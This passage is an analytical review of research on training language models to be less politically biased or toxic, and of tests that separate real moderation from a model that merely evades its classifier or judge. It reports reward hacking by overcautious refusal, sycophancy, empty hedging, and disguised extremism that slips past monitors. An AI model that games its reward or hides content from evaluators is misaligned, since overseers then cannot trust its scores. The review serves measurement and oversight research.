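Unlike El and Zou, some researchers have included a bias or harm score in the training reward, and their models don't have to win over an audience. Their experiments show whether a model that improves on one measure also improves on others, or finds a way to score well without becoming less biased or harmful.

### Overt and covert bias

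The closest case to an extremity penalty comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The paper distinguishes two kinds of political bias. Overt bias is an open leaning, such as a preference for one party's policies. Covert bias is unequal treatment of comparable subjects from opposing sides, even if the model never openly takes a position.

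In the main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticised particular laws, practices and movements. Each answer is defensible on its own, and the bias is visible only when somebody compares them. A questionnaire could therefore place a model exactly in the centre while its answers to requests like these still favoured one side.

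Phan and colleagues test for covert bias with paired prompts. They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked a model to explain why each subject is good, bad, right or wrong, using five wordings of each request, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of prompts.

### Two empty ways to score well

A model judge scores the answers on two metrics. For Sentiment Consistency, it reads both answers in a pair and rates the difference in rhetoric and framing from 0 (none) to 2 (frequent bias). It is guided by a list of 38 techniques, including hedging only on inconvenient facts and demanding stronger evidence from one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how directly and substantively each answer does what the user asked, also from 0 to 2, scoring each answer separately. Phan and colleagues report the average for each metric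 as a percentage, with 100% as the best.

Helpfulness Consistency doesn't compare the two sides, despite its name. A model that fully helps one side and always refuses the other scores 50%, and so does a model that gives both sides half-hearted help.

A model can raise its Sentiment Consistency by answering every political prompt with the same caveats, or by refusing them all, because its paired answers will then be symmetrical. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, shows something like this pattern. It had the highest Sentiment Consistency of the existing models tested (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%).

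Instructions can have a similar effect. Anthropic publishes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for Claude to be even-handed. When Phan and colleagues added it to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of this fall comes from different standards of helpfulness. Under Anthropic's prompt, the model should end one-sided arguments with opposing perspectives, while the judge gives lower scores to answers that discuss such perspectives at length.

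The opposite shortcut is to agree with every prompt. A model that praises or condemns whatever the user names will raise its Helpfulness Consistency. Phan and colleagues argue that this lowers Sentiment Consistency, because each answer manipulates the reader in the direction the prompt suggested. But the judge is told to look for differences between the two answers and may find none if both are equally one-sided, so the claim doesn't follow from the judge's instructions. On prompts that asked it to argue a case, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment, so near-total compliance didn't prevent a fairly high sentiment score.

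### A reward that multiplies balance by helpfulness

Political Consistency Training uses both metrics as training targets, although the training judges work differently from the test judges. Phan and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts asked how good or bad something is, and a judge rewarded helpful answers to these. The other half asked the model to talk about a political topic.

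For these open-ended prompts, the judge compared the model's answer with two anchors, one covertly left-wing and one covertly right-wing. It gave the answer a slant score from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the midpoint. It also rated the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward is

r = r_bias × r_help,

where r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 for a moderate slant and 1 for a strong one. The factor r_help is 0 for an answer without substance, 1 for fence-sitting, and 3 for a substantive answer that reaches a conclusion. The table compares this product with what the model would earn if the two parts were added.

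| Answer | r_bias | r_help | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Moderately slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but empty | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the balance and substance scores were added, an empty answer would earn 4 points for balance alone, as much as a substantive answer with a strong slant. Multiplying the scores gives the empty answer nothing, because its substance score is zero. Multiplication also makes substance more valuable in a balanced answer. Moving from fence-sitting to a real conclusion adds 8 points if the answer is balanced but only 2 if it is strongly slanted, whereas it would add 2 in both cases if the scores were summed.

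This scoring doesn't fully prevent hedging, because a balanced answer that takes no position still scores slightly higher than a substantive answer with a strong slant. It also relies on the judge to recognise substance, so a model that learned to add convincing but meaningless conclusions to its answers could earn the full 12 points.

Phan and colleagues state that training on either metric alone leads a model to use the corresponding shortcut. The paper's tables give no scores for a model trained this way, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

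### Results and transfer

After training, Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best existing model by average score, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The comparison favours Qwen because it had trained on closely related goals. A Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% still leaves considerable bias, equivalent to an average rating of 0.77 on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. The helpfulness result limits how unequally the model can treat the two sides, because even if the whole shortfall came from one side, that side would still score 90.2%.

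Sentiment Consistency rose by at least 32 points on all five test wordings. One of them, which asks the model to "tell me how" good or bad something is, closely matches the training prompts. If the model had only learned to handle that wording, it would have improved much less on the other four.

Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the training judge and GPT-5.5 as the test judge, then repeated the test with three more judges. The trained model came first every time. On Sentiment Consistency, its lead over the best of six other models was 21.0 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but only 8.1 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

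They also ran three tests that were not used in training. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which checks whether a model helps both sides of a dispute equally, the trained model scored 98%, up from 82%, and refusals fell from 4% to zero. This test resembles Helpfulness Consistency, so it is fairly close to what the model had learned.

Another test estimated the rate at which the model would trade lives from one group for lives from another, where a rate of 1 means it values them equally. The researchers averaged the absolute logarithms of these rates to measure the distance from equal value. For race, this distance fell from 1.58 to 0.52, which means the typical difference in value fell from a factor of about 38 to about 3. The distance also fell for political orientation, religion and public figures.

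The third test comes closest to measuring stance. The model chose between two American policy proposals at a time, drawn from a set of 136, and the researchers used its choices to place it on an axis where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump scores 9.7. Training moved it from −8.1 to −5.0. It could answer only A or B, so softer wording can't explain the change. But radical choices on opposite sides can cancel out, as on the Political Compass Test. The politicians' positions also came from a language model simulating their preferences.

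### Symmetry without moderation

A speechwriting model that wrote equally radical and heated speeches for every party could score 100% on both metrics, since its answers would be helpful and show no difference between the sides. From these scores, a campaign office that works for one candidate would learn how the model treats the candidate's rivals, but not how extreme the candidate's own speeches are. Phan and colleagues accept that a strong stance isn't necessarily biased, and give the example of a person who hates cats but dislikes all other animals just as much. For a chatbot that serves users of every party, symmetry may be the right goal.

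The training does discourage an extreme tone. An answer that otherwise qualifies for the top helpfulness score has its reward cut from 2 to 1 if its language is hyperbolic. The model can therefore earn more by framing an extreme proposal politely, but it gains nothing by dropping the proposal.

Symmetry also depends on the choice of pairs. The pairs include affirmative action and meritocracy, empathy and logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. If the evidence justifies more criticism of one subject in a pair, an accurate model will appear biased. The researchers themselves list false balance, or giving equal weight to unequal arguments, as a manipulation technique.

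The anchors raise a similar problem, because they define what counts as balanced. Suppose the left anchor is 3 units from the true centre and the right anchor is 7. Training would then reward the model for moving to their midpoint, which is 2 units to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit any asymmetry between the anchors. They audited the anchor pairs and found that 97.6% of Gemini's were usable. The audit checked whether the two texts were distinguishable and leaned in the intended directions, but it did not check whether they leaned equally far.

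### Shared blind spots among judges

The four test judges come from different companies, which makes it less likely that the improvement reflects one model's peculiarities. However, they all used the same instructions and list of techniques, and they may have learned similar tendencies from similar training data, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that they all miss.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models systematically favour or penalise texts according to how closely the texts resemble particular language models' writing styles. If several judges share this kind of bias, a model could improve its scores by adopting the favoured style. Phan and colleagues' results don't show that this happened.

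Model judges may also overlook vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied features of chatbot answers that include excessive agreement with the user, needless length, and vague general claims. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. A judge with these preferences might score answers higher for hedging or agreeing with the user. Phan and colleagues' instructions warn against hedging and unsupported claims, which should help, but their method uses no human labels of political slant that could reveal what the judges miss.

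### Training with evaluation labels

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get even-handed answers from a model trained only on biased ones. They generated responses to political prompts under four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. For one version of the model, they added a label to each training prompt describing the profile behind the response. At test time, they gave this version a label that was not in its training data, "UNBIASED".

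The model is meant to learn how its answers should vary with the evaluator's preferences, then extend that pattern to an unbiased evaluator. A model trained without labels cannot separate the bias from the rest of the task. The researchers also trained a version with randomly shuffled labels to check that the extra text in the prompt didn't cause the improvement.

| Model | Even-handed answers | Rate of refusals |
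|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The correct labels restored just under half of the even-handedness that the model had lost through fine-tuning on biased text. The model also refused less often and hedged more equally between the two sides, so uniform caution doesn't explain the gain. But the original model, without fine-tuning, was still the most even-handed, so the method would help only a developer who had to train on biased material. Harris and colleagues warn that the judge and the model that wrote the training texts were both versions of Claude, so the judge may have favoured familiar writing.

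Harris and colleagues found that the model's slant followed whatever label they supplied, so a good score under the unbiased label describes only how the model behaves with that label. An operator who tested a model that writes campaign speeches with one label and used it with another could get a reassuring score and slanted speeches. The researchers also warn that someone could misuse the method to preserve hidden faults under weak oversight.

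The effect was unreliable in their other experiment, which trained a model to check simple sums while partly rewarding it for agreeing with users' wrong answers. With correct labels and a strict evaluator at test time, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. But the model learned to respond strongly to the labels in only six of the nine training runs, and it remained sycophantic in the other three.

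### Excessive caution

Hedging and refusal are also common side effects of rewarding models for harmlessness. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overcautious answers among the results of optimising a model too hard against an imperfect reward model.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem in models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. Another also depended on keywords from a reference answer, so a misplaced refusal received less reward. A much larger model that was not used in training then judged the answers.

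| Model size and reward | Answers judged to be reward hacking | Change in quality, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, refusal favoured | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| 2 billion parameters, reference answer checked | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 32 billion parameters, refusal favoured | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| 32 billion parameters, reference answer checked | 11.9% | +0.22 |

When the reward favoured refusal, the small model's reward kept rising while the quality of its answers fell. The larger model exploited the reward less often, but 54.9% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that checked answers against the reference answer reversed the average loss of quality at both sizes. The small model hacked either reward more often on ambiguous questions, which suggests that a political model would be most likely to hedge on borderline topics.

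Adding more checks didn't always help. When Yao and colleagues tried a third reward that also looked for keywords describing the image, the small model's rate of reward hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous questions. The keyword check gave the model one more requirement it could fake. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness factor could fail similarly if the judge rewarded answers that only appeared to reach a conclusion.

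If a campaign-writing model responded to a penalty by producing cautious text with no substance, it wouldn't be evading its score, just as an agent that writes too vaguely for readers to understand isn't evading a moderator. But the model would be useless as a speechwriter, and audiences would probably reject its speeches.

### Implied toxicity

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can favour implied toxicity over explicit toxicity, which classifiers detect more reliably. But when they penalised only a classifier's toxicity score and did not reward hostility, training mostly produced harmless replies, as the campaign model would predict. They also found that further training on labelled examples made classifiers better at detecting implied toxicity.

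*IF-GUIDE* (2025) introduced a method that identifies toxic signals in a model's training data and reduces their influence. The paper also checked the results with a classifier tuned to implied toxicity. The method lowered the classifier's score for the model's worst outputs by a factor of 2.2, while filtering toxic text out of the training data lowered it only from 0.548 to 0.404. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trained a small Llama model to produce less toxic text and found that it also became more accurate at recognising implied hate in tweets.

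*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, cites evidence that standard classifiers still do worse on implied hate than on explicit hate, and that GPT-4o often misreads hateful metaphors. GPT-4o is no longer among the strongest models, so newer models may do better.

### When other measures improve and when they don't

Training can also improve an explicit measure while an indirect one gets worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The researchers asked both models directly whether they agreed with racist associations, and had them match the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative words. Agreement fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the trained one. In the matching task, where an unbiased model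 would score about 50%, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues suggest that safety training works when the model represents a question as being about race. In the matching task, the trained model tended to interpret "black" and "white" as colours, so its safeguards didn't activate. When the researchers made a smaller Llama model represent the words as races, its share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the trained model interpreted the words as colours, its original answers are poor evidence of racial bias. When the prompts instead used names associated with Black and white Americans, the trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time.

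*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found a milder version of the pattern in two small Llama models. As alignment training continued, explicit bias fell but implicit bias stayed roughly the same.

| Study | Measure that improved | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% | Policy preferences moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 |
| *IF-GUIDE* | Explicit toxicity fell | Implied toxicity fell by a factor of 2.2 |
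| *Explicit vs. Implicit* | Explicit bias fell | Implicit bias barely changed |
| Sun and colleagues | Explicit bias fell from 49.6% to 8.1% | Implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4% |
| Yao and colleagues, small model, refusal favoured | Reward rose | Quality fell by 0.98 points |

The studies used different models and methods, so the table can't show why their outcomes differ. Plausibly, they differ because some of the training covered more of the problem. Phan and colleagues rewarded balance across hundreds of topics and included a separate check on helpfulness. *IF-GUIDE* worked on the training data, where explicit and implied toxicity may share sources. The reward that favoured refusal covered only half of the task, and the safety training that Sun and colleagues studied seems to have depended on the model recognising the subject.

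None of these models had to win over an audience that wanted something extreme. Some of the cases show that both measures can improve together, but they are weak evidence about a campaign writer that would lose votes by moderating.

Even on a single measure, an average can hide differences in how often models give bad answers. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They limited its answers to two tokens, which are words or parts of words, so that they could calculate the total probability that an answer would contain a term from a fixed list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly made such answers less likely but then made little further progress, because the model rarely produced them and so was rarely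 penalized for them. A method that searched for bad answers made them much rarer, though both methods earned almost exactly the same average reward.

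## Tests that tell real moderation from a stable score

Suppose a campaign office scores 1,000 of its writer's speeches every month, and its classifier always flags 100 of them. The speeches may be as extreme as before, or they may have become more extreme while the classifier has become worse at recognising them. To tell which, the office needs to know the classifier's sensitivity (the share of extreme texts it flags) and specificity (the share of non-extreme texts it leaves unflagged).

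If π is the true share of extreme speeches, then

flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

where the last product is the share of false alarms. Solving for π, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates the two error rates from a set of human-labelled answers.

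Suppose the classifier has a specificity of 0.98 and gives a score of 10%. If its sensitivity is 0.8, the true share is 0.08/0.78, or about 10%. If the writer's wording adapts until sensitivity falls to 0.4, the office would still see a score of 10%, but the true share would be 0.08/0.38, or about 21%.

| Out of 1,000 speeches | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 103 | 211 |
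| Extreme and flagged | 82 | 84 |
| Not extreme but flagged | 18 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 100 |

### Limits of the correction

The correction needs the sensitivity measured on the current speeches. If an office measured 0.8 in January and still used that figure in June, after sensitivity had fallen, it could report a true share of 10% even if the actual share had doubled.

The formula fails when the flagged share is below 1 − specificity, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes. A classifier with a specificity of 0.98 should flag about 2% of harmless speeches by mistake, so a flagged share of 1% produces a negative estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge, used to monitor AI agents that handle transactions, that caught only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true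 share from a result of zero. If a campaign classifier flags nothing, the speeches may all be moderate, or the classifier may have missed every extreme one.

The estimate also becomes less certain as the classifier gets worse. In the example, the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1 (called Youden's J), falls from 0.78 to 0.38, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 2.6 points instead of 1.3. Sensitivity is also an estimate. If people identify 100 extreme speeches and the classifier catches 40 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. Even if specificity is known exactly, the corrected estimate of the true share could then be anywhere from 17% to 28%.

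To find those 100 extreme speeches, people would have to read about 475 chosen at random. But then the office could simply use their labels, since 100 out of 475 is 21%, with an interval of about 17% to 25%. This is slightly more precise than the correction. A better use of the classifier is to combine it with the human labels, as in a method called PPI++ that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the correction. The estimate is

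h + λ(F − f),

where h is the share of the labelled sample that people call extreme, f is the share of that sample that the classifier flags, and F is the share it flags among all the speeches. Here λ is a weight that depends on how informative the classifier is, not the size of a penalty. If the classifier is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate relies on people alone.

Both error rates must also be the same for all the texts the office compares. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments on news articles that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to labels from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku, mostly because Haiku raised more false alarms on deeper replies. The standard correction increased this false trend to 2.02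 points per level, because it divided the trend by J without removing the cause.

### What each test predicts

The correction estimates how many speeches are extreme, but it doesn't explain why an office's score fell. To find that out, the office has to compare results that would differ depending on whether its speeches became more moderate or only evaded the measure.

| Test | Evasion predicts | Real moderation predicts |
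|---|---|---|
| People label fresh speeches for stance | The classifier's sensitivity falls, and people find as many extreme speeches as before | People find fewer extreme speeches |
| Held-out measures score the speeches | They fall less than the penalised score, or not at all | They fall too |
| The intended audience describes the position it heard | The same position as before | A milder position |
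| Somebody restates the speeches in plain words before scoring | The score returns towards its old level | The score stays low |
| Researchers measure readers' attitudes | Readers move towards the radical policy as much as before | Readers move towards it less |
| Researchers compare writers trained with and without the penalty | The scores differ but the stances don't | Both differ |

The results can also fall in between, since a writer may moderate a little and disguise the rest.

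### Fresh labels from people

Researchers have used human labels to check detoxification, which means changing a model to produce less toxic or unsafe text. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), a classifier counted 84 unsafe English responses from a small model before editing and 7 after. Two annotators labelled the same responses and counted 88 before and 3 after. If the edited model had been evading the classifier, the annotators would have found more unsafe responses after editing than the classifier did, but they found fewer. The results in Chinese were similar.

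For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per model. Human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective API's scores, so the detoxification methods did make the models' output less toxic. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". An office that re-estimates a classifier's sensitivity should therefore also re-estimate how often its flags are correct.

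Neither study included questions about political positions. Welbl and colleagues' raters followed instructions adapted from Perspective API's, so both the raters and the classifier could have given politely worded extremism low ratings. A campaign office would have to ask its labellers which policy a speech supports, and include some who know the audience's vocabulary.

The office must also draw some of the sample from unflagged speeches, since that is where missed extremism would be. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Its system samples posts with high risk scores more often, then weights each sampled post to cancel the over-sampling. This makes violations 6–11 times as common in the sample without biasing the estimate. A language model labels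 the posts, and people check a random subsample drawn in the same way, so the estimated error rates reflect current content.

This design should cope fairly well with evasion that affects only the risk score. A disguised post would enter the sample less often but count for more when it did. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its confidence interval widened by 63%. The estimate would still be wrong if the language model and the human checkers didn't recognise the disguised posts either.

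When violations are rare, most errors are false alarms, so Pinterest treats unexpected rises as suspect until someone checks them. An office worried about evasion should examine unexpected falls just as closely.

### Judges with different leanings

Held-out measures are cheaper than human readers, but they can miss the same things as the penalised score. Phan and colleagues used separate judges for training and testing, and Welbl and colleagues filtered one model's outputs with their own classifier before evaluating them with Perspective API. For a political score, it also helps to use judges with different political leanings.

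Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, audited Wikipedia and Grokipedia, whose articles come from xAI's model Grok. They asked Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek to rate each encyclopedia's articles on the same 1,394 politicians, using a five-point scale from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour. They based the politicians' ideologies on experts' ratings of their parties, so that the models would not define the categories used to study their own bias.

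All four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which had written the Grokipedia text. Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference, 0.04 points compared with 0.24 for Claude. The judges' ratings differed much more on the amount of bias. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles as neutral, and Claude only 25%.

A campaign office can therefore trust the direction of a score change that several judges agree on more than the level of any single judge's scores. It should also use the same judges before and after a penalty. Switching from Claude to DeepSeek in between could have more than tripled the share of texts rated neutral, even if no text had changed.

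The panel's agreement is still limited evidence. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that finds most leading models left of centre, with mixed results for Grok, so the panel may have had no clearly right-leaning member. They also did not compare the panel's ratings with those of human annotators. A judge rating neutrality might also miss an extreme policy in a campaign speech, since campaign speeches are supposed to take sides.

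Human texts on the same subjects can serve as a baseline. For *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues had models reply to political posts on X in place of 1,186 real users, whose own replies were on record. The researchers scored vocabulary, political leaning and toxicity separately. When the models were given a user's past posts instead of only a political label, their replies became more partisan and more toxic. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users leaned Republican about 45% of the time with the label and 95% with the posts.

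A campaign office could similarly compare its writer's speeches with the candidate's own statements on the same issues. Separate scores for tone and policy would show whether the speeches were milder in tone but just as radical in policy. The scores would have to measure how extreme a position is as well as which side it favors. Nudo and colleagues' classifier labels a post as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral, so it can't distinguish a mild Republican reply from a radical one.

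### Asking the audience and restating the speech

The most direct test is still to ask the candidate's supporters, who are the intended audience, what the candidate would do if elected. The office should also ask a group of outsiders. If outsiders hear a milder position after the penalty but supporters don't, the writer has probably started using coded language.

In published comparisons of detoxified models, raters usually judge tone rather than stance. In *DExperts* (2021), three people compared each pair of texts, one from a model steered away from toxicity and one from another model, and chose the less toxic. The same format would work for stance if raters were asked which text took the more extreme position.

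Supporters may project their hopes onto a vague speech, and people who know a candidate may answer from memory. The office can check for both by including a moderate speech under the same candidate's name. If supporters hear a radical programme in that speech too, their answers are weak evidence about the text.

Restating a speech can change its tone while keeping its stance, which lets an auditor separate the two. *DetoxLLM* (2024) is evidence that software can do this when turning toxic text into non-toxic text. In a sample of 200 texts, human raters judged 67.5% of its rewrites of toxic texts to be non-toxic and faithful to the original meaning. An auditor would need the reverse, a neutral statement of what each speech proposes and whom it would affect. Because restatement changes the score of any text, the auditor should restate speeches from before and after the penalty in the same way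 and compare the scores of the restated versions.

The score also has to depend on the speech's content. A toxicity classifier that rates "the candidate would bar this minority from office" as calm will give the restated speech a low score whether or not the writer has moderated, so a judge of political positions would be more suitable. The person or model restating the speech can also introduce errors by missing coded language or adding a hostile meaning that wasn't there.

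Yue and Vance used a narrower kind of rewriting to find the cause of their false trend. They suspected that Haiku was treating "you" as a sign of toxicity, since people address each other more often in deeper replies. Haiku flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article when it said "you" but not when it said "they". Replacing "you" with third-person wording throughout a 5% sample removed two thirds of the false trend. An office could test a suspected form of evasion the same way, by reversing one change in wording and measuring how much of the drop in the score disappears.

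### Effects on readers and comparisons between writers

Experiments on readers avoid the need to interpret the text. Researchers randomly assign people to read speeches from before or after the penalty, then ask how much they support a particular radical policy. Support for the candidate would be a poor substitute, because a speech might win more votes by becoming more moderate. Researchers should report results for the in-group and other readers separately, as in the experiments on dog whistles.

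Small effects take many readers to detect. If about half the readers support the policy, a difference of 5 percentage points requires roughly 1,600 readers per group, and a difference of 2 points requires about 10,000. Even a precise result could mislead, because a speech may promote the same radical policy as before but argue for it less persuasively.

A before-and-after comparison can also pick up changes in the news, the audience or the scoring tool, as when a company retrains it without notice. Comparing writers trained with and without the penalty over the same period avoids this, although the competitive version of that experiment has yet to be done. The main danger lies in correcting both writers' scores with one estimate of the classifier's errors. In this invented example, specificity is again 0.98 and the penalty has changed only the wording:

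| Writer | True extreme share | Sensitivity | Flagged share | Estimate if the office assumes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 20% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 20% |
| With the penalty | 20% | 0.4 | 9.6% | 9.7% |

The office would conclude that the penalty had halved the share of extreme speeches.

Fiedler shows that using the same correction for two models can rank them in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but in the raw grades from a judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind. Applying one correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

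The same formula, with a separate calibration for each model, gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when either is concerning. Separate calibration doubles the number of labels needed, but the extra labels are hard to avoid for a penalised writer, because evasion would change the classifier's errors.

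### How held-out measures age

Developers can spoil a held-out measure by using it to choose between writers, even if they never train on it. Suppose the office trains 20 writers that are all equally extreme, scores them with a held-out judge and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen writer will on average appear 3.7 points less extreme than it is. A fresh measure would not reproduce this apparent improvement.

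Choosing writers by the held-out judge's score also does more lasting damage. If one of the 20 writers uses wording that the judge happens to miss, the office is likely to choose that writer, and its wording will carry over into the next round. Developers select for such wording too, but more slowly, when they check the held-out score after each run and adjust λ or the training data until it improves.

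The safest procedure is to settle every choice first, then use the held-out measure once and publish the result. If developers use that result to improve the writer, they need a new measure for the next version. Because nobody may consult the held-out measure during development, it can't help anyone find faults early. An office could therefore keep two sets of measures, one for development and one for the final test.

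Measures also go out of date even when nobody selects on them, because language changes. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that detectors' performance varied considerably from year to year. On this test, versions of one model with more training on adversarial examples (texts meant to fool it) did worse than a version with less. Training a classifier on past evasions may therefore do little to prepare it for later changes in wording.

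Replacing a measure makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. The office has to keep its old speeches and score them again with the new measure to tell whether the writer changed or only the measure did. Pinterest relabels older samples when its policies change, and runs the old and new versions of its risk score side by side before switching. New human labels also cost money, but not much at this scale. If three people each labelled 475 speeches at a minute per speech and $12 an hour, a round would cost about $285 per writer. Using language models for most of the labelling is much cheaper, about 95% less per thousand labels at Pinterest, but the office would again have to check the labeller.

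### Civility and the suspicious auditor

Civil wording has value even when the stance is the same. It spares the people named in a speech from abuse, and it may keep opponents in a discussion they would have left if insulted. A tool such as *DetoxLLM* is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, so a rewrite that does so is a success.

Separate scores for tone and stance let an office report progress on one without claiming it for the other. If the office scored stance alone, its writer would get no credit for dropping insults and so would have no reason to drop them. One objection to giving credit for courtesy is that it may lead voters to consider a proposal they would have rejected if the candidate had shouted it. An experiment on readers' attitudes could measure this effect for a particular speech.

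An auditor who expects disguise can make the opposite mistake and find extremism in harmless speeches. Haiku made a large error of this kind with comments that used the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single crowdworker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested had the same tendency. Such a judge could therefore overrate the toxicity of a penalised writer that replaced insults with direct appeals to the listener.

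Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered didn't solve the problem, and the false trend among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. High overall agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate trend either. Yue and Vance prove that a judge could reach a Cohen's κ of 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement, and still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Such a judge would make few errors, but they could all be in the places that affect the trend.

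To correct the problem, Yue and Vance have people label a random sample of the comments, weighted towards those that affect the trend most, and use these labels to correct the model's predictions. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. To diagnose the problem, they use a placebo test, calculating the trend from only the comments that people consider harmless. Any trend that remains must come from false alarms. A campaign office could run a similar test by having people pick out moderate speeches by the penalised and unpenalised writers and giving only those to its auditor. If the auditor finds hidden extremism more often in the penalised writer's moderate speeches, its evidence of evasion comes at least partly from its reaction to the new wording.
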